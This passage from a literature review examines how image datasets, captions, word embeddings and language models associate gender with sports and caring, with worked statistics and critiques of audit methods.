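### Video

Audits of video are rarer and less precise. Kinetics, a collection often used to train models that recognise actions, contains 306,245 YouTube clips of 400 actions. When Kay, Carreira and colleagues released it in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017), they checked each action for gender balance. In 340 of the actions, neither gender dominated or the gender was mostly impossible to tell. The other 60 include "dunking basketball", which is mostly male, and "cheerleading", which is mostly female. The count of 340 doesn't show how many actions are balanced, because it includes those where gender was mostly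 impossible to tell, for example, if only hands are visible.

Kay and colleagues found little sign that the imbalance affected a classifier trained on the clips. It correctly recognised every clip of women playing poker, an action with more men, and every clip of women throwing the hammer. However, Kinetics has only about 100 test clips per action. If one in ten shows a woman, each of these results covers only about ten clips, and a classifier that gets 26% of such clips wrong would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting all ten right.

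In *FIBER* (2021), a test in which models fill in phrases missing from video captions, 10.9% of the missing phrases were male-related and 6.2% were female-related. The counts are not separated by activity, so they don't show whether the gap differs between sports and caring.

*Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert, 2026) uses a more careful method but does not apply it to gender. The researchers rendered 8,400 artificial videos, repeating each motion in the same setting with seven skin tones, and used them to test models trained on Kinetics. In one example, changing only the skin tone changed the predicted action from "jumpstyle dancing" to "juggling soccer ball". They write that nobody had previously analysed how fair such models are across human appearances. Comparing men with women this way would be harder, because body shape, hair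 and clothing may all have to change at once.

### How little of this concerns caring

Almost none of these audits measured caring. The objects and activities associated with women, such as teddy bears and cooking, are not evidence of caring. REVISE's distance measure would not help much to detect it either, because a stranger on a park bench can be as close to a child as the child's father is.

PHASE has a class for caring, but only 127 of the dataset's 35,347 people are in that class, compared with 6,725 doing sports. Garcia and colleagues do not report how many of the 127 are women.

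Part of the shortage comes from disagreement among the annotators. They chose "Helping and Caring" 786 times, but only 127 people received the label by majority vote. That is about six votes per person labeled, compared with about three for sports. More than half of the votes for caring must have gone to people whom most annotators did not see as caring.

Even 127 people would be enough for a rough answer. If 60% of them were women, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 69%, well above the 35.6% for PHASE as a whole. The labels are public, so anyone could do the count.

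The closest measure of women's share of caring in these photographs is FACET's "nurse" class, which has 535 women and 322 men, or 62% women. The class is defined by occupation, so it includes nurses who are not caring for anyone in the photograph. Nearly a quarter of the nurses have no gender label, compared with about 8% of the soccer players. Masks may be one reason, since Gustafson and colleagues mention that many doctors and nurses in the collection are wearing protective equipment because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of women could be anywhere from 48%, if all the unlabeled nurses are men, to 71%, if they are all women.

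Gender may also have influenced whom the annotators labelled as nurses. Someone in scrubs could be a nurse or a doctor, and the annotators had to choose a main class. If they tended to call women nurses and men doctors, the stereotype entered through the activity label rather than the gender label. Combining the two classes removes that effect and gives a female share of 55%, compared with 40% among FACET's patients, who appear in similar settings. The skew towards women therefore seems specific to people giving medical care rather than common to all hospital photographs, but the figures cover only two professions and exclude parents, childminders and people looking after a relative at home.

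## Reading how captions, names and questions describe men and women

A model trained on a collection with equal numbers of male and female surfers may still associate surfing with men if annotators call the men "surfer" and the women "woman".

*Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) distinguishes two ways a stereotype can affect a description. Linguistic bias is a systematic difference in the words people choose for different groups, and it is visible only across many descriptions. An unwarranted inference is a statement that the image does not support, and it can be visible in a single caption. For example, one photograph in Flickr30K, a collection of over 30,000 images with five descriptions each, shows a young woman and a bald man with his arms crossed. Three of the five annotators wrote that a boss or manager was talking to an employee, although nothing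 in the picture establishes that.

The evidence on sports mostly concerns linguistic bias, while the evidence on caring mostly concerns unwarranted inferences.

### "Surfer" or "woman"?

Harrison and colleagues looked for linguistic bias in ManyNames, which has about 25,000 images and an average of 31 names per image. Women and girls make up 47.6% of the people annotators called "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl" in ManyNames, compared with 32.7% in Visual Genome, the larger collection that supplied the images. The remaining shortage is among children, since "boy" is almost twice as common as "girl" in ManyNames, while "woman" is slightly more common than "man".

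Sophia Harrison identified the gender and sport words among the most common names for each image of a person. The gender words are the four above. The 16 sport words are "athlete", "player", "surfer", "skier", "skater", "skateboarder", "snowboarder", "goalie", "soccer player", "basketball player", "tennis player" and five used mainly in baseball: "baseball player", "batter", "catcher", "pitcher" and "umpire".

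The researchers selected the 1,776 images that had at least one name of each kind, so the names showed both the person's gender and that a sport was being played. After discarding images where annotators disagreed about gender, they analysed 527 images of women and girls and 1,219 of men and boys. The female share, 30.2%, is well below the participation figures they cite for American college sport and for English adults.

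For each image, the researchers calculated the percentage of names that were sport words. Sixteen annotators called one surfer "woman" and 14 used "surfer", which gives 46.7%. For another image, 24 annotators used "surfer", six "man", two "boy" and two "person". The researchers report 70.5% for this image, so they must have included "person" in the total, although it is not one of their four gender words.

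The average was 34.9% for women and girls and 46.2% for men and boys. If all 31 names for an image were sport or gender words, that would be about 11 sport words for a woman and 14 for a man. Images varied a lot, with standard deviations of 17 and 19 percentage points. If the percentages roughly follow a bell curve, a random image of a man has a higher percentage than a random image of a woman about two times in three.

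The selection rule probably makes the gap look slightly too small because it leaves out the clearest cases, the men everyone called "surfer" and the women everyone called "woman".

Harrison and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which describes the odds of a sport word rather than its percentage:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −0.62 + 0.47 × male

Here p is the expected fraction of sport words, and "male" is 1 for a man or boy and 0 for a woman or girl. Working backwards gives the percentages:

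- For a woman or girl, the right-hand side is −0.62. The odds are e^−0.62, or 0.54, and p is 0.54 / 1.54, or 35%.
- For a man or boy, it is −0.62 + 0.47 = −0.15. The odds are e^−0.15, or 0.86, and p is 0.86 / 1.86, or 46%.

The regression therefore gives the same information as the two averages. The odds of a sport word are 1.6 times as high for men as for women (e^0.47), but the percentage is only about a third higher.

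The standard error of the male coefficient is 0.02, roughly what one would get by treating every name as an independent observation. Names for the same photograph are not independent, because many people will write "surfer" for a picture that is obviously about surfing. Treating each image as one observation roughly doubles the uncertainty, but the gap of 11.3 percentage points still has a 95% confidence interval of 9.5 to 13.1, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

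### A model trained on these names

Harrison and colleagues then tested a model that another researcher had trained on ManyNames. It assigns a probability to every name in its vocabulary and was trained to match the full spread of names people gave, not just the most common one. The test set contained 89 suitable images, 34 of which showed a female person.

| Who named the people | Women and girls | Men and boys | Gap in points |
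|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, all 1,746 images | 34.9% | 46.2% | 11.3 |
| Annotators, the 89 test images | 28.2% | 49.0% | 20.8 |
| Model, the 89 test images | 36.6% | 48.5% | 11.9 |

On the 89 images used to test the model, its gap was little more than half as large as the annotators' gap. The annotators' gap was much smaller across the whole dataset, and almost the same as the model's, so comparing the model with the whole dataset makes its gap look like an exact copy of theirs.

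Harrison and colleagues found no evidence of bias amplification but had too few images to rule it out. On the regression's scale, the annotators' gap was 0.99 and the model's was 0.26 smaller, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 smaller to 0.26 larger.

The result also applies only to the model's probabilities. An application that showed only the most likely name could still amplify the gap. Even if the model had matched the annotators perfectly on the two surfers above, the application would call one "woman" and the other "surfer".

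### Could the photographs explain the gap?

Gender is the only predictor in the regression, so the coefficient of 0.47 absorbs anything else that differs between the photographs of men and women. The mix of sports is an obvious candidate. Imagine that annotators use sport words 55% of the time for baseball players and 30% of the time for tennis players, whatever the player's gender. Suppose also that 65% of the men and 20% of the women play baseball, and everyone else plays tennis. The averages are then:

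- men: 0.65 × 55% + 0.35 × 30% = 46%
- women: 0.20 × 55% + 0.80 × 30% = 35%

These match the real percentages, yet the imaginary annotators treat men and women identically.

Harrison and colleagues do not report results by sport, so it is unclear how much of the gap arises this way. Baseball could well contribute, because it supplies five of the 16 sport words and its players have specific names, such as "pitcher", that tennis players lack. The list also includes an umpire, who is not a player.

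Whether people name a sport depends partly on whether they recognise it. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared how Dutch, German and American annotators described the same photographs. At least one Dutch annotator thought the game was rugby in each of seven pictures of American football, and at least one American called the game soccer or football in each of three pictures of rugby. Everyone recognised soccer. An annotator who is unsure of the sport may well fall back on "man" or "woman". The ManyNames annotators were mostly American, so they probably named baseball players more readily than players of less familiar games.

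Pose and clothing also matter. Meister and colleagues found that action poses were linked to men in COCO, which is also the source of the ManyNames photographs. A player in uniform swinging a bat is easy to call "batter", whereas someone smiling with a racket is easier to call "woman". A difference in naming that arose this way would still be a gender skew in the dataset, but it would come from the pictures rather than the annotators' choice of words.

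The researchers also inferred gender from the names, so annotators' guesses can distort the result. If most annotators call a snowboarder whose clothing hides their gender "snowboarder" and a few guess "man", the image is counted in the male group with a high percentage of sport words. Such images would raise the men's average even if annotators named recognisable men and women in the same way.

The gap could be larger than 11 points among adults. Annotators might tend to call children "boy" or "girl" whatever they are doing. ManyNames has more boys than girls, and if its sports images do too, children would lower the male average more than the female one.

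A matched design would compare men and women who are playing the same sport, in similar clothing and at a similar distance from the camera. An auditor could pair photographs by hand or add these features to the regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = sport + b × male + c × uniform + d × size + image

The "sport" term gives each sport its own baseline, and the "image" term accounts for similarity among names given to the same photograph. The coefficient b measures the gap between men and women in otherwise similar pictures. If images vary as much as they do in ManyNames, about 40 images of each gender would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 11 points. Detecting a gap half that size would take about 160 of each.

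Auditors can also generate the pairs. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) uses synthetic pictures of workers that vary in gender and race, such as a White male nurse and an Asian female roofer. The researchers used CLIP to check whether the generator had produced the intended gender, and CLIP's results agreed closely with human labels. The same approach could produce two matching pictures of a surfer, one showing a man and the other a woman, but someone would still have to check that the generator had not also changed the pose or the clothes.

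### When gender is worth mentioning

Even if the gap persisted in matched pictures, it might not support Harrison and colleagues' interpretation that people do not think of female athletes as athletes. Each annotator in ManyNames typed only one name, so someone who saw a woman as a surfer but considered her gender more noteworthy would have typed only "woman".

People tend to leave out what their audience would assume anyway. This contributes to reporting bias, a mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme found "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed" in about a trillion words of web text.

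Linguists call an expression marked if it specifies something that the plain form leaves open, as "female footballer" specifies the gender of a footballer. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, explain that people use marked forms more for whatever departs from the norm. If people assume that footballers are men, they have a reason to write "female footballer" but little reason to write "male footballer". Likewise, if they assume that nurses are women, they have a reason to write "male nurse".

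This makes counting phrases a poor way to measure who does an activity. In an invented collection, 90 footballers are men and 10 are women, and annotators mention gender for six of the women and two of the men. An auditor who searched the captions for gendered phrases would report that 75% of the footballers are women, instead of 10%. It is more useful to compare how often annotators mention gender for each group, which is 60% for the women and about 2% for the men. Calculating these rates requires looking at the images, because a caption that says only "footballer" doesn't give the player's gender.

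A single caption that specifies gender proves little about the person who wrote it. Van Miltenburg gives the example of "girls basketball game" in Flickr30K, a caption whose writer may only have been adding a helpful detail.

A gap like the one in ManyNames also need not be specific to sports, since people may treat men as the default in general. CLIP shows a similar tendency. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested how the model ranks "person" against labels that name a gender. CLIP ranked "person" higher for 26.7% of the images of men but only 15.2% of those of women. The images were not selected for sports.

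Repeating the naming study with female-coded activities would help separate the two explanations. If annotators treat men as the default everywhere, they should use "gymnast" and "nurse" more often for men than for women. If they mention gender when it surprises them, they should use these words more often for women, and more often call a male gymnast "man" instead. Harrison and colleagues did not count such names, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

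Tests of language models give some indirect evidence that the default depends on the sport. Biester (2025), in *Sports and Women's Sports*, asked six models from 2024 who had won the medals in Olympic team events that had both a men's and a women's competition, without specifying which. Biester scored the answers from −1 to 1, with positive scores for answers that favoured the men's results. The average was 0.43 for fencing, 0.36 for swimming and 0.05 for basketball, but −0.32 for artistic gymnastics.

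The models were about equally accurate for men's and women's events when the question specified the gender, so lack of knowledge does not explain this pattern. However, the evidence for the reversal comes from one sport, and Biester suggests that coverage of stars such as the gymnast Simone Biles may also influence the answers. The near-zero score for basketball is a little surprising because men are the default in the names of the American professional leagues, the National Basketball Association for men and the Women's National Basketball Association for women.

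Collecting more captions does not remove reporting bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied other information that people tend to omit, such as the number of objects and their relative positions, and found it was rare in captions from the web, paid annotators and models. More detailed instructions produced two to three times as many mentions of numbers and positions for the same COCO images.

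Kamath and colleagues did not test gender, but their approach could show how much the gap in ManyNames depends on asking annotators for a single name. If annotators had to give both the person's gender and the activity, they would no longer have to choose between "woman" and "surfer". Any remaining difference in how often they named the sport would be stronger evidence that they see male and female athletes differently.

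### Questions about men and women

Some datasets pair images with questions and answers so developers can train models to answer questions about images. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, audited five of them, all of which use COCO photographs. They sorted questions by gender words such as "she", "man" and "wife", and ignored questions that mentioned both genders or neither. The datasets had 1.7 to 2.1 times as many questions about men as about women.

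Sports come up more in answers to questions about men than in answers to questions about women. In VQA 2.0, the most widely used of the five datasets, the 20 most common answers to questions about men include "frisbee", "skateboard", "skateboarding", "baseball", "tennis", "surfing" and "surfboard". For women, "tennis" is the only sports answer in the top 20. "Skateboarding" appears 835 times in answers about men and 60 times in answers about women.

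Part of that difference exists only because there are more questions about men. Hirota and colleagues correct for this with a bias score:

bias score = M / (M + r × W)

An answer's score is M / (M + rW), where M and W are the numbers of times it appears for men and for women, and r is the number of questions about men divided by the number about women. A score of 0.5 means that the answer is equally common for both, relative to the number of questions about each. VQA 2.0 has 64,990 questions about men and 31,690 about women, so r is 2.05. "Skateboarding" appears 835 times for men and 60 times for women, so it scores 835 / (835 + 2.05 × 60), or 0.87. Relative to the number of questions, it is almost seven times as common for men.

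The score reflects both the annotators' word choices and what the pictures show. If most skateboarders in COCO are men, correct answers will mention skateboarding more often for men even if annotators ask the same questions about men and women. To isolate the annotators' contribution, an auditor would have to compare how often questions about pictures of male and female skateboarders concern skateboarding rather than, for example, clothes or hair.

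Hirota and colleagues found a hint of such a difference in answers to questions that begin "what is this". Common answers for men included "surfing", "skateboarding" and "skiing", while those for women included "posing", "sitting" and "smiling". This too could come from the photographs, given the differences in pose that Meister and colleagues found.

Stereotypes are easier to identify when the answer to a question cannot be determined from the image. Hirota and colleagues looked through more than 300 examples from each dataset and found a photograph with the question "Why is the woman surfing?" and the answer "to burn off calories". Another question was whether a woman was a mother or a coach, and the recorded answers were "mother", "coach" and "unknown". They found such examples in three of the datasets but not in GQA, whose questions are generated automatically, or Visual7W, whose makers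 filtered out questions that the image could not answer. They did not count these examples or check whether similar questions about men were less common.

The audit contains little else about caring. The answers most strongly associated with women include "wine", "knife" and "cake", which relate to food, and none of the reported answers describes looking after someone.

### Calling a woman with a baby "mother"

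Van Miltenburg found that Flickr30K annotators commonly described older people with children around them as parents. He lists this among several unwarranted inferences about relationships, such as describing small children as siblings or groups of young people as friends. He inspected part of the collection and did not count how often each inference occurred. Because "parents" is gender-neutral, the finding does not show that annotators link caring with women.

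Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen later compared English, Dutch and German descriptions of 1,014 Flickr30K images, with five descriptions per image in each language. They report that Dutch and German annotators made unwarranted inferences throughout, especially about women with infants, whom they often took to be the mothers. In one case, annotators in all three languages suggested that an older woman was a grandmother.

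Neither paper reports how often annotators called a man with an infant the father, so the result shows that people guess at family relationships, but not that they do so more readily for women. For example, if annotators wrote "mother" in 60% of descriptions of a woman with a baby, writing "father" in 60% of descriptions of a man with a baby would show the same habit for both genders, while writing it in only 30% would show that they more readily see the woman as a parent.

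It is hard to predict which way a stereotype would shift the captions. Annotators who associate caring with women might assume that a woman with a baby is the mother but describe a man with a baby as just "a man". But if the man surprises them, they might feel more need to explain his presence and so write "father" more often. Van Miltenburg describes a related tendency from psychology, that people give more explanations for behaviour that does not fit a stereotype, but he did not test for it in Flickr30K.

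An unwarranted inference can still be correct. Many women in family photographs probably are the children's mothers, and some annotators may be guessing from experience. But a captioning model that learns to write "mother" whenever a woman holds a baby will also mislabel nannies, nurses and aunts.

Van Miltenburg's study of how people describe babies offers a method for making the missing comparison, because it compares descriptions of different groups in similar pictures. He took all 697 Flickr30K images with the word "baby" in a description and sorted them by what they showed. Annotators mentioned ethnicity for five of the 504 images of white babies, three of the 66 of Asian babies and four of the 36 of Black babies. These counts are small, and in some of the Asian cases the ethnicity word described the mother rather than the baby.

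An auditor could sort the same photographs by the gender of the adult and count "mother" and "father" in the descriptions. The gender labels would have to come from the photographs, since the descriptions contain the words being counted. Photographs with one adult would be easiest to interpret, because a second adult can influence whom annotators take to be a parent.

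## Measuring the association in text corpora and language models

Most text used to train language models has no photograph to check it against, and counting gendered phrases in it is as misleading as in captions. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", while "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Most audits of text therefore use word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

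### From contexts to a gender score

A program builds an embedding by processing billions of words and adjusting the numbers that represent each word to fit the contexts in which it appears. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) explains that every context "nurse" shares with "she" or "her" moves it slightly towards the female words. The words need not appear side by side, so the phrase "male nurse" has much less influence on the embedding than on a simple count.

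The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The gender score of a word w is a subtraction:

gender score(w) = average cosine of w with female words − average cosine of w with male words

Real embeddings often have 300 numbers per word, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "she" is (0.8, 0.6), "he" is (0.6, 0.8) and "nanny" is (0.96, 0.28). Each list has length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products:

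- "nanny" and "she": 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.94
- "nanny" and "he": 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.80
- gender score of "nanny": 0.94 − 0.80 = 0.14

If "boxing" is (0.28, 0.96), its score is −0.14. Some researchers subtract the other way round, which reverses the signs. Others subtract "he" from "she", do the same for several similar pairs, and average the results to get a "gender direction". They then measure how far each word points along it. None of these scores is a female share, so a score of 0.14 cannot be used to calculate what proportion of nannies in the text are women.

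### Softball and the receptionist

Bolukbasi and colleagues scored occupations by gender in a word embedding trained on Google News articles. The three most female were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and "nanny" was seventh. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. The researchers also generated 150 word pairs that differ roughly as "she" differs from "he". At least five of ten workers judged 29 of the pairs stereotyped, including volleyball–football, softball–baseball and nurse–surgeon.

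A sport can also pass its gender association on to words that have nothing to do with sport. To show this, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the occupations that were closest to "softball" relative to "football", and the reverse. They then removed the gender direction from each pair of words, rescaled the lists to length 1 and calculated the similarity again:

gender portion = (similarity before − similarity after) / similarity before

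If the similarity fell from 0.20 to 0.15, gender would account for 25% of it. The results were:

| Occupation | Closer to | Gender portion |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | softball | 67% |
| Waitress | softball | 35% |
| Registered nurse | softball | 29% |
| Bookkeeper | softball | 20% |
| Pitcher | softball | −1% |
| Maestro | football | 42% |
| Businessman | football | 31% |
| Footballer | football | 2% |

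The word "receptionist" is close to "softball" mostly because news articles use both in the kinds of contexts where words for women also appear, whereas "pitcher" is close to it because pitchers play the sport. A program that matched CVs to jobs by similarity could therefore favour a softball player for a receptionist's job without processing a word for her gender. The example is weaker evidence about caring, since 71% of the link between "registered nurse" and "softball" remains after the gender direction is removed.

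### Sports and care words scored directly

Kozlowski and colleagues scored how feminine or masculine nine sports are in word embeddings. In the Google News embedding, softball and tennis scored as feminine, soccer as nearly neutral, and hockey, boxing and baseball as masculine. To check such scores, they asked 398 Americans to rate 59 words, including the sports, from very feminine to very masculine. The correlation between ratings and scores was 0.88 for Google News and between 0.78 and 0.90 for three other embeddings.

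Some of the 59 words were easy to classify, such as "blouse", "tuxedo" and the first names "Molly" and "Jake", so the result for sports alone is more informative. Where people rated two sports significantly differently, the embedding put them in the same order as the raters did 87.9% of the time. Nine sports make only 36 pairs, so that is probably 29 correct out of 33, compared with about half by guessing. The order also reflects American views. The Croatian students in the survey described earlier mostly called soccer male and tennis equally male and female.

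Jobs in sports and care appear on a single scale in *The Moral Choice Machine*, which scores whole sentences instead of single words by inserting each occupation into a template. Positive scores are female:

| Care job | Score | Sports job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.724 | Referee or umpire | −0.646 |
| Midwife | 0.718 | Coach | −0.582 |
| Nanny | 0.649 | | |

These are among the most extreme scores of all the occupations tested, but a strong score need not reflect a stereotype about who does the job. "Actor" scores −0.609, probably because English has a separate word for actresses. The table covers only jobs, so it has no score for playing football or looking after a parent.

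*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) used embeddings trained on American text from each decade of the twentieth century to list the ten adjectives most associated with women. In 1910 the list included "charming", "placid" and "delicate". By 1990 it included "maternal", "caring", "emotional" and "protective". This is direct evidence about caring as a trait, but not about who does care work.

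Garg and colleagues also found that the share of women in an occupation explained 46% of the variation in its gender score in Google News. But when they put that share and people's stereotype ratings into the same regression, only the ratings still predicted the score. A gender score is therefore closer to a measure of what people believe about an activity than of who takes part in it.

All of these researchers chose in advance which words to study. An alternative is to collect the most gendered words in a corpus, group them by meaning and see which subjects appear. With this method, *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* (2020) found that the subjects most often linked to men in Google News were power, violence, religion and sports. *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (2020) also found sports among the frequent subjects linked to men in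 an online community. There were 38 groups of family words for women and 19 for men, but the examples, such as "maternity", "birthmother" and "paternity", are about being a parent rather than looking after someone.

Sports journalism can treat men and women differently even when they play the same sport. *Tie-breaker* (2016) compares the questions that journalists asked male and female tennis players. For each word, the researchers calculated the percentages of men and of women who had ever been asked a question containing it, then listed the words with the largest gaps. The men's list includes "clay", "tiebreaker", "serve", "volley" and "shots", while the women's includes "nervous", "friends", "mom" and "father". The women's list also has "seed", "draw", "winning" and "champion", as well as "love", which is both an emotion and a tennis score. Because all the players play tennis, this is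 better evidence about wording than a comparison across all sports, although the players' results and personalities could still influence what journalists ask.

### "Family" is not caring

The best-known measure of gender in text is the word embedding association test, which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017 as a counterpart to the Implicit Association Test for people. It compares two lists of words:

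test score = sum of gender scores for list 1 − sum of gender scores for list 2

*Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) reproduces the two relevant word lists. The family list is "home", "parents", "children", "family", "cousins", "marriage", "wedding" and "relatives". The career list is "executive", "management", "professional", "corporation", "salary", "office", "business" and "career". Neither list includes a sport or a word for looking after someone.

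Researchers have repeatedly found that word embeddings place female words closer to family and male words closer to career. According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Caliskan's team found this pattern in embeddings trained on large public corpora. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) describes a version of the test with longer word lists, and *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews* (2024) reports a score of 0.29 ± 0.07 for an embedding trained on interview transcripts. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* extends the test to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and a large collection of web pages in 75, and also measures stereotypes about science and the arts. The stereotypes it measures were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries.

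None of this measures caring, and it may not even show that family words are female. If the eight family words have an average gender score of 0.06 and the eight career words average −0.04, the test score is 8 × 0.06 − 8 × (−0.04), or 0.80. It would also be 0.80 if the family words were exactly neutral and the career words averaged −0.10. An auditor has to report the two lists separately to tell these cases apart.

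*Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, reports results for individual words. Every home-themed word was closer to female words than to male ones, so the result in these books does not depend only on the career words. But the three words with the strongest female association were "wedding", "slim" and "cousins". "Cousins" does not describe care work, and "wedding" may well be associated with women because textbooks describe brides. A test of caring would need words such as "feeding", "babysitting" and "bedside", and no kinship terms.

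### Online images compared with online text

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, measured gender associations in images and text on the same scale. They took 3,495 categories of people, such as "neighbour" and "nurse", from a dictionary database and downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each. Three people labelled the gender of every face. A category scored −1 if all the faces were female, 0 if they were evenly split and 1 if all were male. For text, the researchers used gender scores from the Google News embedding, which covered 2,986 of the categories.

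The two measures had a correlation of 0.5. Both averages leaned male, at 0.14 for images and 0.03 for text, as did 62% of categories in images and 56% in text. The image average means that the average category was 57% male, but the text average cannot be converted to a percentage in this way.

The comparison between images and text depends on how Guilbeault and colleagues rescaled the text scores. The most female category was originally "chairwoman", at −0.42, and the most male was "guy", at 0.33. They rescaled each side so that these became −1 and 1. A raw score of 0.10 towards men therefore became about 0.30, while the same distance towards women became about 0.24. Without "guy" in the list, every other male score would have been larger. They report that other ways of rescaling gave the same result, but the claim that images are more biased than text still rests on comparing a proportion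 of faces with a distance between words.

Their experiment avoids this problem by not using embeddings. In it, 423 Americans searched for descriptions of occupations in Google Images or Google News, or searched for unrelated things such as apples. Annotators counted a text as gendered only if it used gendered pronouns or names. The images that participants chose were far more gendered than the texts, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, largely because a text can leave out a person's gender more easily than a picture of a face can. Participants who had searched for images then gave slightly more gendered ratings of the occupations, by 0.06.

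The 54 occupations in the experiment include a trained nurse, a nurse practitioner and a social worker, but no athlete or coach. Guilbeault and colleagues mainly discuss averages over all categories rather than results for athletes or carers. They published the scores for individual categories on GitHub, so another researcher could extract the results for both groups.

### What language models write

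Researchers can examine the text a language model generates as well as the associations in its training data. For *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continue opening sentences from 402 novels. They used software to sort the words in the generated stories and the original books into 50 topics. Stories about female characters had more about family, emotions and body parts, while stories about male characters had more about politics, war, sports and crime.

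The family topic took up 1.4 percentage points more of the stories about women, a large gap given that the average topic takes up 2%. Some of the gap came from the opening sentences, which differed between male and female characters. Lucy and Bamman therefore also compared pairs of stories that began with the same gender-neutral sentence but in which GPT-3 made the character a woman in one and a man in the other. In these pairs, the gap was half as large, at 0.7 points. They give no equivalent figure for sports. The most common words in the family topic include "baby", "child" and "mom", so it measures caring more closely than the association test does, but it would also count a story about a woman quarrelling with her sister.

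Other tests use fixed items, as stereotype benchmarks do. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, wrote 17 pairs of sentences in the style of a schoolchild, one female-coded and one male-coded. Seven pairs mention sport or a game of catch, and two concern caring. The researchers asked three OpenAI models to imagine who had written each sentence and repeated the question ten times. In the table, 1 means that every imagined writer was a girl and 0 that every one was a boy, with nonbinary writers counted as 0.5:

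| What the child writes about | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gymnastics | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Practising football with a cousin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Playing basketball with a brother | 1 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Starting hockey | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Loving football in PE lessons | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Going to a baseball match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanting to be a nurse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wanting to be a firefighter | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
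| Being told to be more caring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Being told to be more tough | 1 | 0.65 | 0.2 |

The models almost always assigned a girl to the female-coded sentences, and often to the male-coded ones too. For the five sentences about football, basketball, hockey and baseball, the average rate of assigning a girl was 0.58 with GPT-3.5, 0.29 with GPT-4 and 0.22 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o, the newest of the three, was closest to the traditional stereotype of sports as male.

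GPT-3.5's answers were about a girl whether the teacher had asked for more caring or more toughness, so they show no link between girls and caring in particular. GPT-4o's answers were about a girl every time for "caring" but mostly about a boy for "tough".

Fulgu and Capraro suspect that developers' later training to make answers inclusive has led models to put girls into male-coded roles but not boys into female-coded ones. GPT-3.5 described the child as a girl nine times out of ten when the child had drawn a self-portrait of a boy, and in five of those cases it mentioned diversity when asked why. A model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of the cause, but the corpus studies make it unlikely that GPT-3.5 learned from ordinary text to link basketball with girls.

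Evidence on more recent chatbots is thinner. *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) reports on 112 story prompts given to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Men in the stories had plans and ambitions, while women had emotions, relationships and caregiving roles. This is the most direct recent finding about caring, but it comes from a newspaper opinion piece, and 112 prompts are few for judging four chatbots. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-written animal stories, cites an earlier finding that ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women in some stereotypically male occupations as well as in stereotypically female ones. For sports, the Olympic questions that Biester put to six models from 2024 remain better evidence than any of these stories.

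### Tracing a United Nations claim

In July 2026, Open Magazine's *AI Isn't Neutral* covered what it called a new report by UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. According to the article, AI models consistently connect women with "home", "family" and "children", and men with "business", "executive" and "career". It mentions ChatGPT and Gemini and warns about AI that associates women with caregiving.

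The finding is almost certainly older. In March 2024, Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* listed the same words in a report on a study by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's *Challenging systematic prejudices* names the models as GPT-2 (from 2019), ChatGPT and Llama 2. Gemini was not among them.

All six words in Open Magazine's article also appear on the association test's family and career lists. This suggests that the researchers supplied the words and measured how strongly the models linked them to each gender. The Star's *International Women's Day* (2024), however, describes them as associations in text the models generated. The UNESCO finding closest to care is that one model described women in domestic roles four times as often as men, though domestic roles can mean cooking and cleaning rather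 than looking after people.

### Do the scores predict behaviour?

The main objection to embedding scores and benchmark items is that they may reveal little about how a system behaves in use. Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrated the danger of biased embeddings with a hypothetical search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's for a query about computer science students, but they did not measure this effect in a working search engine.

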